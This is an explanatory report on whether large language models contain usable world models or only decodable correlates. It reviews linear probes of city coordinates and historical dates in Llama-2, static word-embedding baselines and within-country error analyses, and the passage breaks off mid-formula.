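# Telling world models from decodable correlates in language models

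## World models, probes and correlates: the question and its terms

A computer system can store geographical knowledge in different ways. It can store the latitude and longitude of every city, as a navigation program does, and calculate distances and directions from them. Or it can store the words that tend to appear near each city's name in writing, such as *fjord*, *ski* and *Norwegian* for Oslo, and *Nile*, *desert* and *Arabic* for Cairo. A system with only the word lists can still answer many questions correctly. It can put Oslo north of Cairo, for example, because fjords and skiing are associated with northern places. But it will have trouble comparing Oslo and Bergen, whose lists are mostly the same, and it cannot work out which cities lie within 200 kilometres of a straight line from Oslo to Rome. The system with coordinates can calculate that, even if nobody prepared it for the question.

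Large language models, the neural networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn mainly by predicting the next piece of text in a large collection of writing. Nobody builds a map into them, yet *Language Models Represent Space and Time* (Gurnee and Tegmark, 2023) recovered the approximate positions of cities from the numbers inside Meta's Llama-2 models. Either the models have formed something like a map, or their word associations are rich enough to let an outsider draw one. The difference matters most for untested questions, where a map would keep working and associations might not.

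### What a probe measures

A language model cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. A series of layers then updates these lists. Each layer computes a token's new list from its old one and the lists of the tokens before it, so by the middle layers the numbers at "Oslo" can reflect much more than the spelling. The list a layer computes for a token is called an activation. In the Llama-2 models, an activation has between 4,096 and 8,192 numbers, depending on model size. Gurnee and Tegmark recorded activations at the last token of each place name.

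Activations are unlabeled numbers. To find out whether they contain information about a property such as latitude, researchers train a probe, a small separate model that predicts the property from the activations. Most probes are linear, which means they multiply each number by a fixed weight and add up the results.

Suppose that activations had only two numbers, and that these were (5, 1) for Oslo, (3, 1.4) for Rome and (2, 1) for Cairo. The true latitudes are about 60, 42 and 30 degrees north. A probe could then use this rule:

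latitude = 10 × first number + 5 × second number + 5

The rule gives the right answer for all three cities, but this proves nothing, because it has three adjustable parts (two weights and a constant). With only three cities, some rule of this form will fit almost any activations, even random ones. The rule has to be tested on held-out items, which here means cities not used to set the weights. If the activation for Helsinki is (4.6, 1), the rule gives 56 degrees, while the true latitude is 60. Suppose it also gives 40 for Madrid, which is correct, and 28 for Port Sudan, which is at 20.

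The usual score for such predictions is R², the share of a quantity's variance that the predictions account for:

R² = 1 − (sum of the probe's squared errors) ÷ (sum of squared errors from always guessing the mean)

The mean latitude of the three held-out cities is 40. Guessing 40 every time gives squared errors of 400, 0 and 400, which add up to 800. The probe's squared errors are 16, 0 and 64, which add up to 80, so R² is 1 − 80/800 = 0.9. R² is 1 for a perfect probe, 0 for one that does as well as guessing the mean, and negative for one that does worse. A probe that put Helsinki at 20 degrees and Port Sudan at 60 would get −3.

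Real probes have thousands of weights and can easily fit coincidental patterns in the training cities. Gurnee and Tegmark therefore used ridge regression, which finds the weights W that minimise ‖Y − AW‖² + λ‖W‖², where A holds the activations, Y holds the true coordinates, and λ sets the penalty on large weights.

A property is decodable if a probe can predict it on items that the probe was not trained on. But a probe can succeed by detecting something that only correlates with the property. *Beyond Decodability* (2026) gives the example of grammatical categories. A probe that seems to detect nouns and verbs may only be recognising particular words, which is enough to predict the category because each word usually belongs to just one. Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, points out that places in one region tend to share terms for language, culture and weather,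 and that writers describe historical figures in the vocabulary of their eras. A network that tracks vocabulary will therefore have similar activations for neighbouring cities whether or not it has a map. The probe might even supply the geography itself. If a model registered only which country a city is in, a probe could still score well by learning the coordinates of each country's centre from its training examples.

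A decodable correlate is information that lets a probe predict a property although the model does not represent or use that property as such. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) describes a check for one form of it, the control task, in which researchers give words random labels and see whether the probe learns those too. A probe that learns them is probably memorising words. But the check does little to detect reliance on regional vocabulary, which is not random and carries over to cities the probe was not trained on.

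### What counts as a world model

Whether a decodable map counts as a "world model" depends on the definition, and there is no agreed one. The idea goes back at least to the psychologist Kenneth Craik, who in *The Nature of Explanation* (1943) took a model to be any physical system with "a similar relation-structure" to the process it imitates. His example was Lord Kelvin's tide predictor, a machine of pulleys and levers that looks nothing like the sea but combines oscillations as tides do, and so gives the water level at any moment. Craik supposed that an organism carries a "small-scale model" of reality in its head and tries out actions on it before taking them. Such a model must do much more than resemble the world. Its parts must work together as the corresponding parts of the world do, so that someone can find out whether a bridge will hold without building it and sending a train across.

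In *Generative AI's crippling and widespread failure to induce robust models of the world*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus defines world models as "persistent, stable, updatable (and ideally up-to-date) internal representations" of a set of entities in some slice of the world. A database of people and their addresses qualifies, and so does the board position that a chess program revises after every move. In practice, this means that each entity has one record, that answers about the entity draw on that record, and that a change to the record shows up in all the answers. *AI and World Models* (2026) treats the definition as consistent with common usage. Marcus argued in 2025 that language models have no such representations, and cited a chatbot that might call the American actor Harry Shearer British one day and American the next. Newer models may well get Shearer's nationality right,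 but that would not show whether they have a stable record of him.

Researchers in interpretability, the study of what goes on inside neural networks, often settle for less. Gurnee and Tegmark called their coordinates and dates "basic ingredients" of a world model, and granted that these do not make up a model of causes and change. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, tried to make this looser usage exact. In their scheme the world W gives rise to data X through some process of observation α, which for a language model is people writing things down. The first part of the network, f₁, turns the data into activations Z. The network contains a world model M, say a set of latitudes and longitudes, if a simple function g recovers M from the activations, so that

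φ = g ∘ f₁ ∘ α

where φ is the function that draws the simplified picture M directly from the world. Going the long way round, through text and activations, has to give the same picture.

On its own, this requires little more than a successful probe, so Li and colleagues add conditions to exclude trivial cases. A world model is "learned" only if no equally simple function can compute M directly from the input data. It is "emergent" only if M cannot be computed just as simply from the output, since otherwise the task itself would force the network to contain it. It is "causal" if it helps determine the network's output. The condition on learning matters especially for geography, because word co-occurrence counts already contain a rough linear picture of where places are. Li and colleagues therefore say that more work would be needed before anyone could conclude that Llama-2's geography is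 learned in their sense. They also do not infer a world model from good performance. A program could predict every position in tic-tac-toe from a lookup table of move sequences, and few people would say that it had a model of the game.

Another way to sort the definitions is by the questions that a model can answer. Melanie Mitchell, in *LLMs and World Models, Part 1*, describes a scale that the computer scientist Jacob Andreas proposed, using models of the solar system as the example. A lookup table can answer only the questions stored in it. A map can show which planet is closest to the Sun, but not where the planets will be tomorrow. Predicting that takes an orrery, a mechanical model with moving planets, and predicting the effect of a heavier Sun takes a simulator. Cities don't move, so for them the important distinction is between the lookup table and the map. *Few-Shot Demonstrations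 Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* (2026) makes the same distinction, between a stored list of pairwise relations and a representation of the whole layout. A thousand cities make 499,500 pairs, but a map of them needs only 2,000 coordinates and also covers the pairs that no one has written about.

In this report, a usable world model is an internal structure that matches relations in the world and that the language model uses to answer varied and new questions about them. This definition keeps Craik's idea of relation-structure and Marcus's idea of a single source behind many answers. It does not require simulation, because a map of cities does not need it.

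### Four claims that are easy to run together

The statement that a language model "represents" the location of Oslo can mean any of the following:

1. The information is present. Activations vary with location in some systematic way.
2. It is in an accessible format, so that a simple readout such as a linear probe can recover it.
3. The model uses it. If the information in the activations changed, the model's answers would change to match.
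4. It supports new tasks, including questions unlike those in the training text.

Much of the disagreement arises because people offer evidence for one of these as evidence for another. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) reviews how neuroscientists, computer scientists and philosophers speak of representation, and sorts the usage into three levels: representation as information, as usable, and as used. It does not rank the levels, since each suits different research, but it shows that something can count as a representation at one level and not at another. The signals leaving the retina contain the identity of the object in view, but in a form so tangled that the brain needs many further stages of processing to extract it. The texture of a maze's walls might be easy to decode from a rat's brain even though the rat does not use it to find the food.

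Linear probing belongs to the middle level. It shows that a simple decoder can extract information from the system, but Baker and colleagues state explicitly that it cannot show whether the system itself extracts that information. A decodable state may have no effect on anything downstream. To test whether a network uses the information, researchers usually intervene on the activations and observe how the answers change. Li and colleagues describe a clear example, a network trained on Amazon reviews in which a single unit tracked whether the review was favourable. When the experimenters held that unit at one value, the network wrote negative text, and at another value it wrote positive text.

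Even a successful intervention does not settle the claim about new tasks, because what counts as useful depends on the task. The rat that ignores wall texture on its way to the food may need it to climb out of the maze. Similarly, a language model could use something like latitude when it describes Oslo's climate but ignore it when asked which of two cities lies further north.

### Why errors are informative

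Behaviour can sometimes give evidence of use without any intervention inside the system. Baker and colleagues mention studies in which frogs kept hunting as before when experimenters replaced worms with cardboard cutouts of similar shape and movement. This suggests that frogs detect prey by features that worms and cutouts share, but the inference would be wrong if the cutouts triggered a different mechanism.

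Mistakes are a rich source of such inferences, because accuracy hides so much. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, start from the observation that two systems can reach the same accuracy by very different strategies, and ask whether they fail on the same items. Suppose that two systems each get 80 of 100 questions right about which of two cities lies further north. If their mistakes were independent, they would be both right or both wrong on about 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of the questions. Error consistency, or κ, measures how far the observed agreement departs from that figure:

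κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) ÷ (1 − expected agreement)

With both systems at 80% accuracy, κ is 1 if they miss the same 20 questions. If they never miss the same question, they agree on only 60% of the questions and κ is −0.25. Geirhos and colleagues compared image-recognition networks with people and found that the networks' errors closely resembled one another's but overlapped with human errors little more than chance would predict.

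An answer about a place can be wrong by 50 kilometres or 5,000, and in a particular direction. The error pattern is the size and direction of these mistakes across many items. If a system has a map with one coastline tilted, it should misplace the towns along that coast in a consistent way and make matching errors in the distances and bearings it gives. A system that relies on word associations should make mistakes where those associations are misleading. For example, it might place Réunion, a French island in the Indian Ocean, too close to Europe. Craik remarked that any working model is bound to break down somewhere because it differs from the thing it models.

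Geirhos and colleagues treat similar errors as necessary but not sufficient for a shared strategy, since two different sorting algorithms always return the same sorted list. Errors may also be similar because the systems have a common origin. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models' mistakes agree more when the models share a developer or a base architecture. A mistake can also occur when the underlying representation is good. Someone who puts on prism glasses reaches to the wrong side of a cup although nearly all the visual information is intact, and Baker and colleagues count this as possible misuse of a good representation. Philosophers disagree about whether representation requires the possibility of misrepresentation. Harding, whose criteria *Representation in large language models* (2025) discusses, says it does, because misrepresentation should explain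 failure. The paper drops that requirement on the ground that neither representation nor misrepresentation explains anything alone.

Psychologists studying human mental maps could not probe activations, so they inferred the maps' structure from systematic mistakes, such as the common belief that Reno is east of San Diego, when it is actually west. The question is whether the same method can distinguish a usable world model from a decodable correlate in a language model, which has also learned from much text written by people who make the same mistakes.

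## Reading coordinates and dates from a model's activations

In October 2023 Gurnee and Tegmark ran the names of tens of thousands of places, people and events through Llama-2 and trained linear probes on its activations to recover the locations of the places and the dates of the people and events. Much of the argument about whether language models contain maps of the world is still about these experiments.

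### The datasets and the probe

Three of the six datasets cover space. The largest has 39,585 places worldwide, including cities, lakes and buildings, with coordinates from DBpedia, a database built from Wikipedia. The other two have 29,997 places in the United States and 19,838 in New York City, down to individual schools and bridges. The remaining three datasets cover time: the death years of 37,539 historical figures from the past 3,000 years, the release dates of 31,321 songs, films and books since 1950, and the publication dates of 28,389 *New York Times* headlines from 2010 to 2020.

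At every layer, Gurnee and Tegmark saved the activation of each name's last token, the only one that can reflect the whole name. They fitted a separate probe for each layer, model and dataset. The ridge regression they used has an exact solution:

Ŵ = (AᵀA + λI)⁻¹AᵀY

As before, A holds the activations and Y the true coordinates or dates, and I is the identity matrix. When λ is zero, this is ordinary least squares, and a larger λ pulls the predictions towards the average. They chose λ by leave-one-out cross-validation, taking the value that gave the best predictions when each training item was predicted from all the others.

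They also tried to keep giveaways out of the test set by putting all works by the same artist, and all buildings in the same New York complex, on the same side of the split. In the world dataset, about a quarter of the names originally ended in a state or province, as in "Dallas County, Iowa". They changed these to the form "Iowa's Dallas County" so that the probe would not read the activation at "Iowa". But later tokens draw on earlier ones, so the activation at "County" can still contain the fact that the place is in Iowa.

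### The scores

These are the R² values on held-out items, measured 60% of the way through each model's layers. Model sizes are in billions of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts.

| Dataset | Linear, 7B | Linear, 13B | Linear, 70B | Nonlinear, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World places | 0.881 | 0.896 | 0.911 | 0.926 |
| US places | 0.799 | 0.825 | 0.864 | 0.869 |
| New York City places | 0.219 | 0.237 | 0.359 | 0.312 |
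| Historical figures | 0.785 | 0.804 | 0.835 | 0.839 |
| Songs, films and books | 0.788 | 0.806 | 0.885 | 0.884 |
| Headlines | 0.564 | 0.645 | 0.746 | 0.739 |

Larger models did better on every dataset. Scores rose steadily through the first half of the layers and then levelled off.

An R² of 0.911 still allows large errors in location. The root-mean-square error is √(1 − 0.911), or about 30%, of the coordinates' standard deviation, which is large because the places span the globe. When Barenholtz repeated the analysis with the 7B model and got nearly the same R², the median error for about 6,000 held-out places was roughly 760 kilometres. An error of that size is small enough to tell France from Egypt but too large to reliably tell Paris from Lyon, which are about 390 kilometres apart.

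The nonlinear probe had a hidden layer of 256 units, so it could have detected encodings that a weighted sum misses. It scored at most 0.02 higher than the linear probe on world places and lower on several other datasets. Gurnee and Tegmark took this as strong evidence that the models represent space and time linearly, or at least in a linearly decodable way.

Putting a question such as "What is the latitude and longitude of" before the name made almost no difference to the scores, but putting ten random tokens before it or writing it in capitals lowered them. So the information appears when the model reads the name, even if the prompt doesn't ask about location.

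### Did the probe supply the geography?

Gurnee and Tegmark tested whether their probes were only turning country membership into coordinates. They trained probes with one country left out, then used the probes to locate places in that country. They did the same with US states, New York boroughs, centuries, decades and years.

They scored these tests by proximity error, because a 500-kilometre mistake matters more on the crowded American east coast than in Siberia. A proximity error of 0.07 means 7% of predicted points lay closer to a place's true location than its own prediction did. Random guessing gives 0.5. With the 70B model, the average error for a country rose from 0.071 to 0.164 when the probe was trained without data from that country. For New York boroughs it rose from 0.262 to 0.433, close to chance. For historical figures it barely changed, from 0.115 to 0.119.

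The probe tended to place held-out countries in the right direction but at the wrong position. Gurnee and Tegmark inferred that the model has coordinates of its own and that the probe memorises how to convert them into degrees. They called this weak evidence, which seems right. A probe trained without France is still trained on Belgium, Switzerland and Spain. If French towns share features with those countries, such as "Western Europe" or "French-speaking", the probe will put France near them even if the model stores no coordinates. The historical result is weaker still, since a held-out century usually has neighbours on both sides, and its vocabulary probably falls between theirs.

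Other checks were more favourable. Probes trained without one type of place, such as natural landmarks, could still locate that type fairly well, with an error of 0.147, compared with 0.113 when the type was included in training. So the models seem to represent location in much the same way for lakes as for cities. The probes also worked on activations reduced to their top principal components, the directions of greatest variation. They needed far fewer components to put places in the right order than to predict their coordinates.

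### From coordinates to a "literal world model"

The final evidence came from individual neurons, the units inside a layer that each compute a weighted sum of the activation and write a result back. Gurnee and Tegmark looked for neurons whose weights pointed in nearly the same direction as the probe's. Some of these tracked the location or date of every type of item in the datasets, although nobody had trained them on coordinates. One neuron in the 7B model had a correlation of 0.77 with the release dates of songs, films and books, and fixing it at different values changed the decade the model predicted for a famous song.

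A neuron can correlate with latitude without representing latitude. Switching off one "space neuron" worsened predictions most in passages about climate, such as those that classify a town as tropical savanna. This is what we would expect if the neuron tracked tropical weather.

The paper's first version concluded that language models learn "not merely superficial statistics, but literal world models". It based this on several findings taken together. The representations of place and time were linear, held under most changes of prompt, were shared across different types of entity, and appeared in neurons trained only to predict text. The argument is weak because it assumes that superficial statistics would look different, and the paper did not run the same probes on a system that has only superficial statistics. Gurnee and Tegmark also wrote that they "conjecture, but do not show" that these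 representations underlie a fuller causal model, and the version published at ICLR in 2024 used the milder phrase about basic ingredients.

Marcus replied the same month, in *muddles about models*, that a correlation with location is not a representation of it. He added that no sensible person would place dozens of cities in the Atlantic, as the published map did. Ernest Davis, a computer scientist Marcus consulted, also objected that the map shows longitude as a line from −180 to 180 degrees, although the two ends meet.

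Both flaws may come from the probe. The researchers trained it to predict longitude as a single number, so it could not have produced a circle. When a probe cannot determine whether a town is in America or Europe, it keeps its squared error low by predicting a position between them, in the ocean. Another of Davis's questions is harder to answer. If someone asks the model how far one of these misplaced cities is from a correctly placed one, does the answer contain the same mistake? Davis bet "very long odds" that it would not. If that is right, the model does not use the decoded positions to answer.

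### What a probe score leaves open

*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) introduced the random-label check and tried it on ELMo, a language model from 2018. Probes were trained to name each word's part of speech, and then to reproduce labels that were drawn at random from the same set of 45. Each word kept its random label wherever it appeared. A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the random one, while a probe with a hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%. The difference between the two scores, which the paper calls selectivity, was 26.0 points for the linear probe and 4.5 for the probe with a hidden layer. The two probes did about equally well on the real task, but the one with a hidden layer could have got most of its score by recognising words.

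*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects to the design because the control task gives "love" the same label every time, although the word can be a noun or a verb, so the best strategy for the task is pure memorisation. The method is still in use, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, treats high selectivity as a sign that a representation genuinely encodes the property.

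Comparing a probe's accuracy on real coordinates with its accuracy on random ones is too lenient a test for maps. No probe could predict random coordinates for places outside its training set, so even a probe that relied only on regional vocabulary would look highly selective.

Control tasks also cannot show whether the model needs the information. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only pairs in which every main verb was in the past tense, so tense was useless for the task. Probes still identified the tense of new sentences about 80% of the time, against 50% for guessing, and did roughly as well as on networks trained with mixed tenses. Much of the tense information came from the pretrained word vectors the networks started with. In another experiment, with artificial strings,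 probes detected a randomly inserted letter with accuracy well above chance.

Unlike these networks, a language model must predict text of every kind, and location surely helps with some of it. But the model may not use location in a given answer. In *More than Correlation*, which appeared soon after Gurnee and Tegmark's paper, Chen, Gan and colleagues (2023) intervened on the activations of smaller models to test whether location affects their answers. Ravichander and colleagues also remark that a probe's failure can be more informative than its success. By that standard, the New York result is one of the firmer ones, since neither type of probe found much of a city map in Llama-2.

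### Decoding since Llama-2

Feuerstein, Klimkowski and colleagues (2026), in *Recovering Temporal and Geographic Signals from Language Model Embeddings*, did without a trained probe. They used embedding models, which turn a whole text into one list of numbers, mainly for search engines. They took a few pairs of texts that lie far apart in time, such as an early and a late speech, and added up the differences between their vectors:

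d = Σ (p₁ − p₂)

The direction d then serves as a time axis, and every other text gets a score for how closely its vector aligns with d. So few examples leave little room for memorisation.

They scored the resulting order by Kendall's τ, the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order. For US State of the Union addresses from 1988 to 2019, three pairs of speeches gave a τ of 0.79 with one model, meaning about 90% of pairs were in the right order. OpenAI's ada-002, a model from 2022, reached 0.59. For place names, two pairs gave a τ of 0.615 for latitude and 0.795 for longitude.

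On daily news from 2020 to 2025, the axis could sort dates between its endpoints but failed on earlier and later ones. An axis that worked like a calendar would order those dates too. Feuerstein and colleagues suggest that the axis reflects gradual changes in what the news was about, and they list jargon and grammar as other possible sources. The axis still ordered dates when they masked years, events and people's names, though they call that result preliminary.

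They also suggest that the model may represent longitude as a circle, because cities from Tokyo eastward to Manhattan came out in good order across the point where longitude jumps from 180 to −180. This evidence is thin because they sorted each of three stretches of the globe separately and did not test whether the stretches join up, and because the texts included each city's country.

Work on newer language models has mostly confirmed that coordinates are readable. *Can LLMs Learn to Map the World from Local Descriptions?* (2025) recovered them with linear probes from newer Llama models, but a linear probe given the activations of two places predicted the distance between them with an R² of only 0.20. This low score is not evidence against a map, because distance is √((x₁ − x₂)² + (y₁ − y₂)²), which no weighted sum of the four coordinates can produce. A linear probe would fail even if the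 activations encoded the coordinates perfectly. *From Geographic Memory to Spatial Generalization in Large Language Models* (2026) used nonlinear probes on GPT-OSS, Qwen and Gemma models, and found lower errors after training that explicitly tied descriptions to locations. This shows that training can make location easier to read, but it is weak evidence about what models learn from ordinary text.

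Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, offer an explanation of why linear probes work so well. They assume that how often two places or two years appear together in text depends only on the distance between them. They prove that word vectors learned from such counts encode position as a set of waves, the longest of which are the strongest. A linear probe can combine these waves into a nearly straight line, as a Fourier series does.

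The slowest waves roughly sort the items, and the faster ones supply the exact values. This would explain why Gurnee and Tegmark needed fewer components to rank places than to locate them. In the theory, the squared error is proportional to r^(−1/D), where r is the number of components and D is the number of dimensions, so halving it takes twice as many components for years and four times as many for places on a map. Karkada and colleagues found the predicted shapes in large language models as well as in simple word vectors, so any system that learns which names tend to appear together may acquire a readable map.

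## How much of the map is already in word statistics

In *Language Encodes Geographical Information* (2009), the psychologists Louwerse and Zwaan recovered a rough map of the United States from newspaper text, fourteen years before Gurnee and Tegmark's experiments and with a much simpler method than a neural network. They chose 50 large American cities and took samples of three to five million words each from the *Wall Street Journal*, the *New York Times* and the *Los Angeles Times* of the mid-1990s. They counted which words appeared in which paragraphs, then used latent semantic analysis to compress the counts into a list of 300 numbers for each word. Two cities get similar lists if their names appear with similar words, even if no paragraph mentions both.

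The next step was multidimensional scaling, which arranges items on a plane so that similar ones lie close together. The procedure uses no true coordinates, so it cannot supply the geography itself, as a trained probe might. One axis of the plane correlated with longitude (r between 0.29 and 0.61, depending on the newspaper) and the other with latitude (0.32 to 0.44). This is a poor map. When 28 students in Memphis marked the same cities on a blank sheet, their average positions correlated at 0.81 and 0.83.

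Newspaper stories often open with a city and its state, so shared state names could have produced the result. To check, Louwerse and Zwaan counted how often two of the city names appeared within four or five words of each other in a trillion words of web text, which gave correlations of 0.36 and 0.32. How often city names appear together therefore reflects some of the layout even without state names, but most pairs appear together so rarely that detecting this took a collection about 250,000 times larger.

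Early neural language models hardly improved on word statistics for predicting where cities are. In *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?*, Liétard, Abdou and Søgaard (2021) probed for the coordinates of 3,527 cities in the language models BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2, and in Word2Vec, which gives each word one fixed vector. With a linear probe, the mean error was 3,077 kilometres for the best language model, 3,447 for Word2Vec and 4,498 for GPT-2, compared with about 6,900 when they shuffled the coordinates. With a small nonlinear probe, Word2Vec had the lowest error of all the models, at 2,612 kilometres. Word2Vec's vectors were also much more similar for two cities in the same country (0.51 on average) than for two in different countries (0.24).

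Llama-2's maps are far more accurate, so the comparison had to be made again.

### Llama-2 against fixed word vectors

Barenholtz tested a baseline of static embeddings on Gurnee and Tegmark's places and historical figures, using their division into training and test items. Static embeddings are fixed vectors learned from which words occur together. Each word or entity has one vector, so "Springfield" has the same vector in every sentence. For names of several words, Barenholtz averaged the words' vectors.

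Even this crude average recovers about half of the variance. For the locations of places around the world, GloVe, Word2Vec and fastText word vectors had R² values of 0.50, 0.56 and 0.59 respectively, compared with 0.88 for Llama-2-7B. For the year a historical figure died, the values were 0.50, 0.42 and 0.57, compared with 0.79 for Llama-2.

Averaged word vectors cannot distinguish the many places called Springfield, so Barenholtz also tested Wikipedia2Vec, which has a separate vector for each entity with a Wikipedia article. The results below cover the 5,984 test places and 4,707 test figures that have such a vector, and they include Pythia-2.8B, an open language model with 2.8 billion parameters.

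| | Places: R² (latitude / longitude) | Places: median error | Figures: R² | Figures: median error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe, average of words | 0.48 / 0.55 | 3,480 km | 0.54 | 175 years |
| Wikipedia2Vec, average of words | 0.61 / 0.66 | 2,879 km | 0.65 | 150 years |
| Wikipedia2Vec, entity vector | 0.79 / 0.79 | 2,448 km | 0.80 | 109 years |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.77 / 0.81 | 1,192 km | 0.74 | 124 years |
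| Llama-2-7B | 0.89 / 0.90 | 758 km | 0.82 | 84 years |

The entity vectors' R² matches Pythia's on places and is statistically indistinguishable from Llama-2's on dates. This seriously undermines the use of a high R² as evidence of a world model, but people still use it that way. In September 2026, Feuerstein and colleagues presented decodable time and place as a further indication of representations that reflect the real world.

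The baseline compares less well when error is measured in kilometres. Pythia's median error is half that of the entity vectors, although the R² values are nearly the same. R² depends on squared errors, so a few very large misses can outweigh many good predictions. Pythia apparently puts most places fairly close to where they belong and some on the wrong side of the world, while the entity vectors are moderately wrong about nearly everything.

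The extra accuracy also comes from the model's layers, which process the name in context. Before the first layer, a token's vector in Llama-2 or Pythia is a static embedding, and on places it scores about the same as GloVe and Word2Vec. Averaging these input vectors over all the tokens of a name brings both models only to 0.52–0.60.

Comparing place names with other words helps show what their static vectors contain. For each frequent word, Barenholtz measured its similarity to each place name and correlated those similarities with the places' coordinates. Names of places farther east tended to be closer to British spellings such as *learnt* and *organising*, and names of places farther west to *ucla* and *purdue*, two American universities. Southern names tended to be closer to *dengue* and *madagascar*. Correlations for single words were as high as 0.45, even though none of the words refers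 to a coordinate. In an earlier version of the paper, which used 86 large cities, similarity to "cold" minus similarity to "warm" correlated with latitude at 0.61.

### What a high R² rewards

Most of the differences in latitude between places in the world are differences between countries. The share of variance that lies between groups is

η² = Σ n_g (ȳ_g − ȳ)² ÷ Σ (y_i − ȳ)²

where y_i is the true value for item i, ȳ is the overall mean, ȳ_g is the mean of group g and n_g is the number of items in the group. Take four cities with rounded latitudes: Oslo at 60 and Tromsø at 70 in Norway, Cairo at 30 and Aswan at 24 in Egypt. The overall mean is 46, and the squared distances from it add up to 196 + 576 + 256 + 484 = 1,512. The country means are 65 and 27, each 19 degrees from the overall mean, so the numerator is 4 × 19² = 1,444. That makes η² about 0.96.

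Suppose a predictor is given only the country each city is in and always answers with that country's mean. Barenholtz calls this an oracle because it doesn't have to infer the country. It gets an R² of 0.96 with no information about which of two Norwegian cities is farther north.

A probe can even score well while reversing the north-south order of the cities in every country. If it swaps the latitudes of Oslo (60°) and Tromsø (70°), and those of Cairo (30°) and Aswan (24°), its R² is still 0.82. Another probe might place the Egyptian cities exactly but put both Norwegian cities 20 degrees too far south. Its R² would be only 0.47, even though it orders the cities in each country correctly. To measure ordering within groups separately from differences between them, Barenholtz subtracts each group's mean from the predictions and from the true values, then correlates the remainders. With countries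 as the groups, this within-group r is −1 for the first probe and +1 for the second.

In the real data, η² is 0.96 for latitude and 0.97 for longitude when the groups are countries, and 0.996 for year of death when they are centuries. An oracle given only the country or century therefore beats every language model that Gurnee and Tegmark tested, including the 70B version of Llama-2.

| Within-group r | Latitude within continents | Latitude within countries | Longitude within countries | Year of death within centuries |
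|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 0.33 | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.64 | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.80 | 0.35 | 0.23 | 0.12 |

Llama-2's strong ordering of places within continents may mostly reflect knowledge of which country each place is in, since the country oracle gets 0.92 there. The ordering is weak within countries and almost absent within centuries. Removing the finer detail improves the probe's predictions. When Barenholtz replaced each of Llama-2's predictions with the average prediction for its true country, R² for latitude rose from 0.88 to 0.93. The same replacement by century raised the score for year of death from 0.78 to 0.94.

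These results don't show that the model has only country labels. The η² is high because of the Earth's geography, and predictions from a perfect atlas would have a high η² too. The oracle shows that R² on world places hardly depends on the part of the map that country labels can't provide. Llama-2's advantage over GloVe within countries is also statistically reliable, though it adds little to the total accuracy.

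### The finer map that the first probe missed

Barenholtz then removed the country information from the activations by predicting each activation from the country alone and subtracting the prediction. This is roughly the same as subtracting the average activation for places in that country. A new probe trained on the remainder had an R² of 0.01 or less, so nearly all of the original score depended on information correlated with country membership.

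But the new probe was better at ordering places within countries. For Llama-2, the within-country r rose from 0.35 to 0.55 for latitude and from 0.23 to 0.53 for longitude. For Pythia, it rose from 0.20 to 0.47 for latitude and from 0.12 to 0.49 for longitude.

This is probably because a probe is fit to minimize total squared error, and about 96% of the error it can reduce lies between countries. The fit will use a direction that separates France from Japan even if that direction scrambles the positions of towns within France. Once the differences between countries are removed, only the positions within them are left to fit. The low within-country figures in the table are therefore partly due to the probe, which extracted much less local geography than the activations held.

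This complicates the sceptical reading, on which a language model's map only sorts places into countries by their vocabulary. The activations order places within a country too, and static word embeddings do not account for most of that order. When Barenholtz also subtracted everything that static embeddings could linearly predict beyond country membership, Llama-2's within-country r fell to 0.46 and 0.39, compared with 0.54 and 0.52 after removing an equally large random part.

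The model's representation may still be coarser than a map. Countries contain provinces, and a model that associates a town with Bavaria rather than Saxony would get some of the order within a country right, for the same reason that it places Norway north of Egypt. Many of the names in the world dataset include the state or province. Repeating the test with provinces as the groups would help show whether the model relies on these associations.

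Dates don't have this complication. After Barenholtz removed the century, Llama-2's within-century r was 0.13, about the same as before. Removing the static structure as well lowered it to 0.03. If these activations contain a timeline, it has no readable detail finer than a century.

### Continents and periods the probe never saw

A random split tests a probe on new towns in countries that are already in its training data. Barenholtz also trained probes with a whole continent left out, then tested them on places in that continent. Probes on every representation then did worse than guessing the mean. Over all five continents, Llama-2's R² was −0.22 for latitude and −0.64 for longitude, while GloVe's was −0.52 and −0.89.

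Some of this failure is unsurprising, because a probe trained without the Americas has hardly any examples of longitudes far west of Greenwich. Llama-2's median longitude error there was 152 degrees. Latitude is a fairer test, because Africa and South America cover the same southern latitudes as Australia. Yet with Oceania left out, Llama-2's median latitude error was 54 degrees, about the gap between Sydney and Mumbai. If one direction in the activations represented north everywhere, a probe trained on the other continents should have done much better on Oceania.

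When none of a country's neighbours are in the training data, predictions of its location lose most of their directional accuracy. This makes Gurnee and Tegmark's test, which held out single countries, look weaker.

For historical figures, Barenholtz divided the death years into five blocks with equal numbers of people. The language models did somewhat better than the baseline, with an R² of 0.19 for Llama-2 and 0.11 for Pythia, while the static vectors all scored below zero. The errors were largest for the first and last blocks, where the probe has to extend the timeline past the dates it was trained on. For the three middle blocks, GloVe's median errors were 156 to 183 years, about the same as its 174 years under a random split. Leaving out a stretch of history therefore barely increases GloVe's error as long as the probe is trained on the periods on both sides. Gurnee and Tegmark found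 the same pattern when they held out single centuries, and evidently a language model isn't needed to produce it.

It is not a sign of precision either. The third block covers deaths from 1386 to 1599. A guess of 1493 for every person in it would never be off by more than 107 years, while Llama-2's median error was 108 years.

### Why word counts contain a map

None of this explains why the co-occurrence of words should have any geography in it. The theory of Karkada and colleagues gives a reason, and it starts from a table of how strongly each pair of words attracts or repels:

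M_ij = (P_ij − P_i P_j) ÷ ½(P_ij + P_i P_j)

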